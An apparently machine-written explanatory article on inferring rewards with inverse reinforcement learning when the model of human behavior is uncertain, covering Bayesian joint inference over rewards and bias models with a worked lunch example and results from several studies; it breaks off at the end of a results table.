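# Inferring rewards under several candidate models of human behavior

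## Why does inferring a reward need a model of human behavior, and what if the model is wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants, expressed as a numerical score, from what the agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the score and searches for behavior that earns a high one. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer may want a robot to imitate a skilled driver, in which case it hardly matters whether the inferred score matches the driver's real motives, provided the imitation improves. Or someone may want to learn what a person values in order to act on it. In that case a wrong score is itself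 a failure, and a system that uses it may pursue something the person never wanted.

Most of the field uses a Markov decision process, a formal model of an agent making choices over time. At each step the agent is in a *state* (the situation it faces) and picks an *action*. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happened, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how the agent behaves. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward. An IRL algorithm tries to infer the reward function from the policy of a *demonstrator*, the person or agent under observation, or more realistically from a few actions sampled from that policy.

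### Why behavior alone is silent

In a small invented example, an assistant program orders lunch for someone and needs to find out whether that person prefers pastry or salad. It observes some choices made on the spot, with the pastries in view, and others made a day in advance. These two occasions are the states, and pastry and salad are the actions. Today's lunch has no effect on tomorrow's, so the discount factor and the transition function don't matter here.

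Suppose a person choosing on the spot between a pastry and a salad takes the pastry three times. These choices suggest that the person likes pastry only if we assume that people tend to take what they like. If the person reliably picks the worse option, the same choices suggest a preference for salad. If the person takes whatever is nearest the till, the choices are evidence of neither preference. The assumption that links wants to actions is the *behavioral model*, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given reward function. In general, observations alone cannot determine this model, however many there are.

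Choosing a model of human behavior still leaves some ambiguity about the reward. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behavior. If the demonstrator always chooses optimally, every reward function that scores pastry above salad explains the three pastry choices equally well. So does a reward function that scores everything zero, because every choice is then optimal.

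### The three standard models

Ng and Russell, who formalized the problem in 2000, assumed *optimality*: the demonstrator always takes a best action. People make slips, so a great deal of later work assumes *Boltzmann rationality* instead, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′.

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The positive number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. Some authors call β a temperature and others an inverse temperature. With β near zero the agent chooses almost at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches optimality. If the preferred lunch is worth one unit of reward more than the other, an agent with β = 2.2 chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)), which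 is 0.90.

Under the remaining standard model, *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its own choices random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL to a family of economic models of choice over time, contrasts this with Boltzmann-based methods, which treat randomness as error in optimizing rather than as part of what the demonstrator optimizes. The two formulas coincide for a one-off choice such as lunch, but differ when a choice affects what happens later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections. The Boltzmann formula values the faster route as if the traveler will never miss a connection. Under maximum causal entropy, a route that depends on getting every later step right loses value, so the direct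 train may be the more likely choice.

A second justification for causal entropy has less to do with psychology. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) presents it as a way to assume as little as possible beyond the data, by choosing the most random of all policies that match the demonstrator's long-run statistics. Recent work, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), still describes the field using the same three models, all of which treat the demonstrator as either optimal or optimal with noise.

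### A wrong answer at 99.9%

People depart from optimality in systematic ways. We can add one such pattern to the lunch example by using two behavioral models. A *steady* person always chooses the same way, as in the Boltzmann calculation above. A *tempted* person gives in to pastry when it is within reach.

| Demonstrator | Probability of pastry, on the spot | Probability of pastry, in advance |
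|---|---|---|
| Likes pastry, steady | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likes salad, steady | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Likes pastry, tempted | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Likes salad, tempted | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Before any observation, each taste has probability 0.5. Steadiness has probability 0.8 and temptation 0.2, independently of taste.

Suppose the assistant uses only the steady model. Under that model, a person who likes pastry chooses it on the spot three times with probability 0.90³ = 0.729, and a person who likes salad does so with probability 0.10³ = 0.001. With even priors, Bayes' rule gives 0.729/0.730, or 99.9%, for "likes pastry". The arithmetic is correct, but nobody checked whether the steady model fits this person. A tempted salad-lover would choose the same three pastries with probability 0.80³ = 0.51.

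More data of the same kind strengthens the wrong conclusion. Over ten on-the-spot lunches, a tempted salad-lover takes, on average, eight pastries and two salads. Under the steady model, that record gives odds of more than 500,000 to one that the person prefers pastry. Changing β does not help, because with two options the Boltzmann formula gives the worse one a probability of at most one half at every β, while the tempted salad-lover takes the pastry, which is the worse option for them, 80% of the time.

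### How much damage can a wrong model do?

A model of human behavior is *misspecified* when it differs from the demonstrator's real behavior. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two contrasting results about misspecification. They measure the error in the behavioral model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the demonstrator takes. The divergence is zero when the true and assumed probabilities agree exactly. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

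When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, even a tiny error in the model of human behavior can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator whose behavior stays within that limit in every state and for every reward function. The recorded actions are this demonstrator's most likely ones, yet the squared reward error exceeds half its largest possible value. (A quarter would be a safer figure, because if the inferred parameter is in the middle of its range, the true value can be at most half the range away. The error would still be large.) The construction raises the demonstrator's probabilities only in very narrow regions around the actions in the data. This adds almost nothing to the divergence used to measure the model's error, but the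 inference depends on the probabilities at exactly those actions. Building such a demonstrator takes an adversary who has already seen the data, and Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues bound the reward error under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameters move away from the values that best explain an action, the log-probability of that action must fall at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature c. Under this assumption, and if a single setting of the parameters fits best, the expected squared reward error is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between true and assumed behavior. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound, though with a small c the bound may be too large to be of much use. The assumption can fail in very simple settings, although it sounds natural that someone who already prefers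 chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also ran experiments in small grid mazes and in the video game Lunar Lander, using simulated biases such as short-sightedness and a policy trained to imitate ten human players. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to the true behavior. This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number (the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad). In the main human test, they also improved the assumed model by blending in the human policy itself, which requires already having that policy.

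In the lunch example, the inference can go wrong without an adversary because the model error is not small. When the person chooses on the spot, the divergence between tempted and steady behavior is 0.017 for a pastry-lover and 1.36 for a salad-lover, so ordinary temptation puts nearly all of the error in the case where the right answer is salad.

Some errors in the behavioral model do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and count an inference as sound if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. By that test, the optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates any departure from its formula, as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and the best action is always the most likely. A later forum post of the same name, which summarizes the paper, gives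 the example of a demonstrator who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. A wrong β does even less harm, because it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for causal-entropy demonstrators: a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. Skalse and Abate place the maximum causal entropy model between the other two in how much error it tolerates. The tempted salad-lover fails the Boltzmann condition, because in the moment the worse option is more likely.

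None of the three models, however, is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed between the inferred reward and the true reward, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. This is because some changes to the reward have no effect on behavior under one discount factor but can have a large effect under another. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step leaves behavior under the discount factor γ unchanged, because the additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant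 fixed by the starting state. Under a slightly different discount factor γ′, a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ is left at every step, and it can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

This is compatible with the bound from Hong and colleagues, which for a short-sighted demonstrator grows only in proportion to the error in the discount factor, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume reward parameters with a unique best fit and a log-concave policy. Skalse and Abate, in their general result, allow any reward function, including one built with the enormous Φ. They call log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that a unique best fit seldom exists in practice, but they accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of their negative results, provided the restricted set contains the true reward. So protection against a small error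 in the model seems to come largely from prior knowledge about the reward. Even that may not be enough against a large error, since the lunch assistant considers only two possible tastes and still becomes confident of the wrong one.

Better psychology can reduce the error, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write down a behavioral model free of it, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The alternative is to avoid relying on a single model. Bayesian model averaging uses several, such as steady and tempted, and weights each model's conclusion by that model's probability given the data. Robust inference uses no such weights and looks for the estimate that performs best under the worst-case model in a set. Cautious planning leaves the reward partly undetermined and picks actions with tolerable results under the reward functions that remain possible.

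## How does joint inference over rewards and behavioral models work?

Joint inference applies Bayes' rule to two unknowns at once, the reward function and the behavioral model. Ordinary Bayesian IRL infers only the reward function. For example, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a posterior over reward functions from a prior over them and one given model of how the expert's policy depends on the reward. Joint inference instead starts from a prior over pairs of a reward function R and a behavioral model M, and computes a posterior over those pairs. The models come from a *model library*, the collection of behavioral models that the method considers.

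### The derivation

A prior P(R, M) gives every pair of a reward R and a behavioral model M a probability before any data arrive. If R and M are independent, the prior is the product P(R) P(M), but the method does not require independence.

The likelihood P(D | R, M) is the probability of the recorded choices D if the demonstrator has reward R and behaves as M describes. It is a product over the recorded choices:

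P(D | R, M) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R, M).

Bayes' rule then gives the joint posterior,

P(R, M | D) = P(R, M) P(D | R, M) / P(D),

where P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all pairs. To find out about the reward alone, we add up the pairs that share it:

P(R | D) = Σ P(R, M | D), with the sum running over all models M.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, followed these steps. Their participants steered an avatar past a virtual robot toward one of three goals. The unknown part of the behavioral model was whether the participant believed the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase the avatar. The three goals and four beliefs make twelve pairs, and summing over the beliefs gives a probability for each goal.

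The same sum has another reading. By the product rule, P(R, M | D) equals P(R | M, D) P(M | D), so

P(R | D) = Σ P(R | M, D) P(M | D).

The factor P(R | M, D) is the posterior over rewards that ordinary Bayesian IRL would give if M were the only model. Joint inference therefore averages the single-model posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its model given the data. Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) state it for any quantity of interest in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*.

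The weight P(M | D) is proportional to P(M) P(D | M). Here P(D | M) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over all reward functions:

P(D | M) = Σ P(R | M) P(D | R, M), with the sum running over all rewards R.

This score averages a model's fit over the prior on rewards rather than taking the fit of the best reward, so a model that explains the data very well with one reward and hardly at all with the others gets only a middling score.

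### Three pastries, four explanations

In the lunch example there are two tastes and two models, so four pairs. The priors are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each steady pair and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for each tempted pair. After three pastries chosen on the spot, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes pastry, steady | 0.4 | 0.90³ = 0.729 | 0.2916 | 0.680 |
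| Likes salad, steady | 0.4 | 0.10³ = 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Likes pastry, tempted | 0.1 | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0.0857 | 0.200 |
| Likes salad, tempted | 0.1 | 0.80³ = 0.512 | 0.0512 | 0.119 |

The products add up to 0.4289. The two pairs in which the person likes pastry contribute 0.3773 of that, so P(likes pastry) = 0.88, compared with 0.999 from the steady model alone. The two pairs that use the tempted model contribute 0.1369, so P(tempted) = 0.32.

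A weighted average of the single-model answers gives the same probability. The marginal likelihood is (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365 for the steady model and (0.857 + 0.512)/2 = 0.685 for the tempted model. Multiplying these by the priors, 0.8 and 0.2, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32. The probability of a taste for pastry is 0.999 under the steady model alone and 0.63 under the tempted model alone, so the weighted average is 0.68 × 0.999 + 0.32 × 0.63 = 0.88.

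The probability that the person prefers salad has gone from about 0.1% to 12%. Almost all of that 12% comes from the possibility that the person prefers salad but is tempted by pastry, which the steady model leaves out. The probability of temptation has also risen from 0.2, because a tempted person tends to take pastry on the spot whatever their taste. Taste and behavioral model were independent before the data but are now dependent. If the assistant learned from another source that the person is tempted, its probability that the person prefers pastry would drop from 0.88 to 0.63. A joint posterior keeps track of this dependence, which separate estimates of taste and habit would lose.

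### Building a library

A library needs models that turn any reward function into action probabilities. One systematic way to build them is to modify the Bellman equation, the standard method for optimal planning. The equation sets the value of a state to the value of the best available action, which is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) changes one part of the equation at a time, with a parameter that controls the strength of each change.

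| Piece of the recipe | Bias that results from changing it | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Noisy choice (Boltzmann) | β |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control: likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | n |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism: good or bad outcomes seem more likely | ω |
| Size of rewards | Loss aversion | c |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring about the best moment instead of the total | α |
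| Discounting | Short-sightedness | a lower γ |
| Discounting | Limited planning depth | h steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | k |

A model of optimism, for instance, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value of that outcome), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. At ω = 0 the person sees the true odds, and as ω grows they become convinced that the best outcome will happen. In a model of limited planning, a person with planning depth h = 1 considers only the immediate reward.

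Modeling some biases takes more than changing one term in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and time in days, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, a preference that flips when day 30 comes. How such a person plans depends on whether they foresee the flip, so the paper models two types of agent. A Naive agent, which doesn't foresee it, sets out for a vegetarian cafe along the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. A Sophisticated agent with similar tastes foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the store. Agents in the paper can also have false beliefs, so a person who walks toward a closed noodle shop may like noodles and not know that the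 shop is closed.

Their library therefore has a discrete part, the agent's type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), and continuous parts: the discount strength k, a noise parameter that plays the role of β, and the agent's initial beliefs. They infer all of these jointly with the utilities. Every type chooses with some noise. This matters because a model with no noise gives probability zero to any slip, and since the likelihood is a product, one slip would permanently rule out that pair of utilities and agent model.

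The simplest continuous case is a single model with unknown β. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, draw many reward functions and many values of β from independent priors and weight each draw by the probability it gives the demonstrations. The weighted draws approximate an integral, which replaces the sum over models. They also find the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offer an alternative that needs no formula for mistakes. This method puts a prior on ε, the most reward the demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. It then estimates the demonstrator's policy from the data and, for each ε, spreads probability over the reward functions under which that policy loses less than ε.

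No value of β fits the tempted salad-lover, so the lunch assistant needs more than uncertainty about β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. A library therefore needs different kinds of models as well as different parameter values. The parameters can also describe things other than mistakes. For example, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) jointly infers agents' rewards and how much they care about one another's rewards.

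The analyst still has to choose which behavioral models to include in the library. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a planner as any mapping from parameters to behavior, where the analyst fixes some parameters by assumption and infers the rest. Fixing a parameter gives one value a prior probability of 1, so a library with a single discount factor, treated as known, has no protection against the errors in that factor that Skalse and Abate found so damaging. There is also no standard list of models to choose from. The forum post *What are biases anyway* reports that there are many ways to construct an agent with preferences and biases, none of which seems very universal, because "bias" covers quite different types of mathematical objects. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of the work. Given a question about what someone believes or wants, it proposes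 a model of that person, runs Bayesian inference and repeatedly adjusts the model. This saves effort, but makes the library depend on what the automated search proposes.

### One model throughout, or a new one at each choice?

The derivation above assumes that the person is steady or tempted for the whole record, and that we don't know which. Real people may be tempted on Tuesday and steady on Wednesday. The two assumptions lead to different likelihoods for a given reward. With one unknown model throughout, we multiply over the choices first and then average over the models:

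P(D | R) = Σ P(M) Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R, M).

With a new model at each choice, we average first and then multiply:

P(D | R) = Π Σ P(M) P(aₜ | sₜ, R, M).

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) calls these a Bayesian mixture and an elementwise mixture. Their formulas look alike but can give quite different answers. Suppose that before each lunch the person becomes tempted with probability 0.2, regardless of the day before. A salad-lover then takes pastry on the spot with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24, and a pastry-lover with probability 0.91. Three pastries have probability 0.24³ = 0.014 for the salad-lover and 0.91³ = 0.754 for the pastry-lover, so P(likes pastry) is 0.98 instead of the Bayesian mixture's 0.88. It is higher because three lapses in a row are plausible for a salad-lover who is always tempted but would be a coincidence for one who is tempted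 one day in five.

The gap widens with more data. Under the steady model alone, the record of eight pastries and two salads makes a liking for pastry almost certain. P(likes pastry) is 0.74 if one unknown model applies throughout, but 0.998 if a new model is drawn at each lunch. So even when the library contains the right models, inference can give a wrong answer with high confidence if it makes the wrong assumption about how long each model applies.

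Models with memory lie between these extremes. Koolen and de Rooij describe them with hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and the next state depends only on the current one. If our diner keeps yesterday's habit with probability one half and otherwise draws a new one with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then P(likes pastry) = 0.94 after three pastries. IRL researchers have used these models mostly for people whose goals change. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), a Markov chain determines which of several reward functions applies, and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) infers a hidden intention for each step of a demonstration. The same mathematics works if the reward stays fixed and the behavioral model switches, but a method that lets only the reward switch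 would have to model a lapse as a change of taste.

Sometimes the observer knows when the demonstrator's behavior changed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects one batch of demonstrations without guidance and another after pointing the demonstrator to features of the task that the first batch left unclear. It uses separate rationality parameters for each batch and one reward function for both.

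### What the mixture guarantees

Joint inference comes with a guarantee about prediction. The *log-loss* of a forecast, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast assigned to what happened. The log-losses over a sequence of choices add up to −ln of the probability assigned to the whole sequence.

The probability the mixture gives the data, P(D), is the sum of w P(D | R, M) over all pairs of a reward R and a behavioral model M, where w is the pair's prior weight. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, which means P(D) ≥ w P(D | R, M) for each pair. Taking −ln of both sides shows that the mixture's total log-loss exceeds the pair's by at most ln(1/w).

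For the tempted salad-lover w is 0.1, so the excess can never be more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats. After the three pastries the excess is ln(0.512/0.4289), or 0.18. The limit stays the same however many lunches follow, so over 100 lunches the mixture loses at most 0.023 nats per lunch relative to an observer who knew the right pair from the start. The inequality holds for every possible sequence of data, as Koolen and de Rooij stress, and does not require any of the pairs to be true. They also point out, as a drawback, that this kind of mixture never predicts better than its best single member.

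If one pair does generate the behavior, the forecasts also converge to the true probabilities. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, over all outcomes and all future steps, is at most ln(1/w). For a tempted salad-lover choosing between two lunches, the assistant's forecast will therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 115 occasions on average, however long it watches.

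None of this bounds the error in the inferred reward. The reward affects the calculation only through the behavior it predicts, and different pairs of reward and behavioral model can predict nearly the same behavior. After three pastries, an observer using the steady model alone is 99.9% sure that the person prefers pastry, and one using the mixture is 88% sure, yet they give a fourth pastry probabilities of 0.899 and 0.897. If a tempted salad-lover took pastry on the spot with probability 0.90 instead of 0.80, every record of on-the-spot lunches would be exactly as likely for that person as for a steady pastry-lover. The odds between the two would then stay at their prior value of four to one however many such lunches were observed, while the forecasts would still easily meet the bound. As Hutter's argument implies, posterior weight concentrates on all the candidates that match the true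 behavior, and these may have different rewards.

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes the general difficulty of inferring quantities that nobody observes directly. In his example, people buy cold drinks on warm days, but a model of their purchases has no weather data. When fitted to sales, the model may attribute the effect of weather to another factor that varies with temperature, or it may estimate that the drinks' utilities are closer together than they are, so that noise can account for the variation. Either way, it may predict similar sales well and still be wrong about what people like. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, whose next cigarette is easy to predict.

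### How much depends on the prior?

The prior over models directly affects the inferred taste. If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.01 that the person is tempted, three pastries give P(likes pastry) = 0.99. Starting from 0.05 gives 0.97, from 0.2 the earlier 0.88, and from 0.5 0.76. As long as both tastes start out equally likely under each model, no prior over these two models can bring the figure below 0.63, because it is an average of the two single-model answers and the lower of those is 0.63.

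The calculation also assumes that temptation is independent of preference. People who like salad and are trying to eat well may be the ones who struggle with pastry. If 35% of salad-lovers and 5% of pastry-lovers are tempted, the overall rate is still one in five, but P(likes pastry) falls from 0.88 to 0.80.

Brooks and Szafir use a uniform prior over models, as do Evans and colleagues. The effect of this prior depends on how the library is divided into models, so it is less neutral than it looks. With one steady and one tempted model at equal weight, the answer is 0.76. Adding a second steady model that differs from the first only in name, and weighting all three equally, raises the answer to 0.82.

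The prior inside each model also matters, because the marginal likelihood averages over it. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior of scale 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, since the prior was already almost flat in that range. But it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because most of the prior now covers values that fit the data badly. The lunch example shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose we did not know how strongly temptation affects salad-lovers and gave their chance of taking pastry a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The probability of three pastries for a tempted salad-lover would then be 0.25 instead of 0.512. This vaguer prior makes the bias look less likely, so P(likes pastry) would rise to 0.94, closer to the steady model's answer.

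More data reduce the influence of the prior over models, but slowly when the models make similar predictions. If the person is a tempted salad-lover, each on-the-spot lunch adds on average 0.044 nats of evidence for that explanation over the steady pastry-lover. The two explanations become equally probable after about 31 lunches if temptation starts with a probability of 0.2, and after about 103 if it starts at 0.01.

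## How well has joint inference worked in experiments?

In simulations, inferring the reward and the behavioral model together usually beats assuming that the demonstrator is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The evidence from people is much more limited. In the most direct test with human participants, Brooks and Szafir found no significant improvement in inferring the participants' goals.

Evidence from human subjects is scarce because researchers can score an inferred reward only against the true one, and nobody can observe what a person really wants. Chan and colleagues imagine an experiment that collects people's behavior together with their reward functions. But the experimenters would have to get those reward functions from the participants' choices or self-reports, and the biases under study may distort both. An experimenter with the wrong theory of the biases could therefore pass the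 test and still be wrong about the participants.

One way to avoid this problem is to simulate the demonstrator, so that the reward and the bias are both known exactly. However, the simulated biases tend to come from the same formulas as the models under test. Another way is to assign goals to human participants. Their behavior is then human, but some biases may not appear when the goal isn't their own. For example, someone who earns points for reaching a picture of a salad has little reason to be tempted by a picture of a pastry. Assigning a goal also leaves part of the reward unknown. Brooks and Szafir told people which square to reach, but still had to estimate from ten participants' data how much each extra step bothered them.

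### Does it help to know the kind of bias?

Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with each of the biases in their modified Bellman equations, computed exact posteriors over the reward, and scored each posterior by its log-loss on the true reward. In small random decision problems, an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did very badly when the demonstrator had some other bias, and could do worse than if it had ignored the data and kept the prior. In one of their grids, for example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one.

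An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Inference also improved on the Boltzmann assumption when the demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead but the observer assumed heavy discounting, or the other way around. These results are encouraging for model libraries, which can't contain every strength of every bias. But the observer used only one assumed model at a time, so the tests don't show whether it could have used posterior weights to pick the right type from a list.

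If the observer models the bias correctly, a biased demonstrator can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one. In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, an observer with no data has a log-loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.383, because the driver merged into traffic similarly under all four rewards. A driver that planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. Watching it reduced the log-loss to 0.690, about the score for giving the true reward a probability of one half. Chan and colleagues caution that using this extra information requires a precise model of the bias.

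The comparison may make the bias models look better than they are, though, because the Boltzmann observer's β was fixed in advance. Fitting β would make the comparison fairer.

### How far does fitting β go?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested that competing approach in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated demonstrators moved around a ten-by-ten grid of colored squares, and the unknown reward was the value of each color. The observer first estimated β from demonstrations of four known reward functions, then used this *fitted* β to infer an unknown reward from five new demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues compared this observer with a *default* observer, which assumed β = 1, and an *oracle*, which had the exact model of the demonstrator's bias. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, on a scale where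 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one.

Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted demonstrators and for those with extremal bias, who care about the best moment rather than the total. When a demonstrator had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an oracle given the exact biases. Fitting β therefore achieved about four-fifths of the oracle's reduction in regret, although the standard errors, around 0.1, are large. In other settings, the fitted observer often did much worse than the oracle.

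Fitting β did not help at all for optimistic demonstrators. The best-fitting β differed from one reward function to another, so a fitted value did not carry over to new rewards. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model did not fit the behavior well under any reward function. The model did fit extremely short-sighted behavior closely, but it fitted about equally well under every candidate reward, so the data could not identify the true one.

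The tempted diner example illustrates the calibration problem. Suppose the assistant fits β to lunches chosen on the spot by tempted people whose tastes it knows. Pastry-lovers choose their favorite 95% of the time, which gives β = 2.94. Salad-lovers choose theirs only 20% of the time, which gives β = 0, the lowest value allowed. Fitting to equal numbers of both gives β = 0.30. The table shows what the assistant would then infer under each approach about a tempted person who takes eight pastries and two salads.

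| Model used by the assistant | P(likes pastry) |
|---|---|
| Steady, β = 2.2 | more than 0.99999 |
| Boltzmann, fitted β = 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Tempted | 0.20 |

Fitting β makes the assistant much less sure of the wrong answer, but only the model with the right kind of bias favors salad. One reason, identified in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, is that a low β for a whole situation also discounts the choices in which the person escaped the bias. A tempted salad-lover is four times as likely as a tempted pastry-lover to take salad on the spot, so each salad choice is strong evidence of a preference for salad. In a model with β = 0.30, the ratio is only 1.35.

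### Why is it safer to guess β too low?

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it, and explain why with three short results. If the demonstrator makes the best choice, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the observer assumes. Raising β concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards. And if the demonstrator mistakenly makes a choice that earns Δ less reward than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), so an observer who assumes a high β nearly rules out the true reward after one such mistake.

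If a steady person who prefers salad by one unit of reward happens to pick pastry once, an observer who started from even odds and assumes β = 1 still gives a probability of 0.27 that the person prefers salad. The probability is 0.10 if the observer assumes β = 2.2, and 0.007 with β = 5. If the person had picked salad, the three probabilities would have been 0.73, 0.90 and 0.993. An observer who assumes a lower β therefore learns more slowly from choices that match the person's preference, but can recover more easily from one that doesn't.

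Assuming too low a β can still hurt inference, since an observer who assumes β = 0 learns nothing. The asymmetry Ghosal and colleagues found concerns regret, which depends only on whether the inferred reward leads to good behavior. When they instead measured the distance between the true and inferred reward values, underestimating β did increase the error.

### Can a neural network learn the bias?

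A library works only if someone can write down the relevant biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward function that best reproduced the demonstrator's behavior.

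Inferring the planner and the reward together requires assumptions, because any reward can explain any behavior if it is paired with the right planner. Shah and colleagues first assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't distinguish a planner that maximizes a reward from one that minimizes its negative, so they added one of two further assumptions. For one algorithm, they assumed access to the true rewards for some tasks, which it uses to learn the planner. For the other, they assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it starts with a network trained on simulated optimal behavior and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

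They tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes. Six followed their plans without noise: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters (Naive and Sophisticated), one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Six more were noisy versions of these. For baselines, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator. They also compared the algorithms with an exact planner that assumed optimality. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged within each group.

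| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, Boltzmann assumed | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, planner learned starting from optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, optimality assumed | 96 | 48 | 72 |

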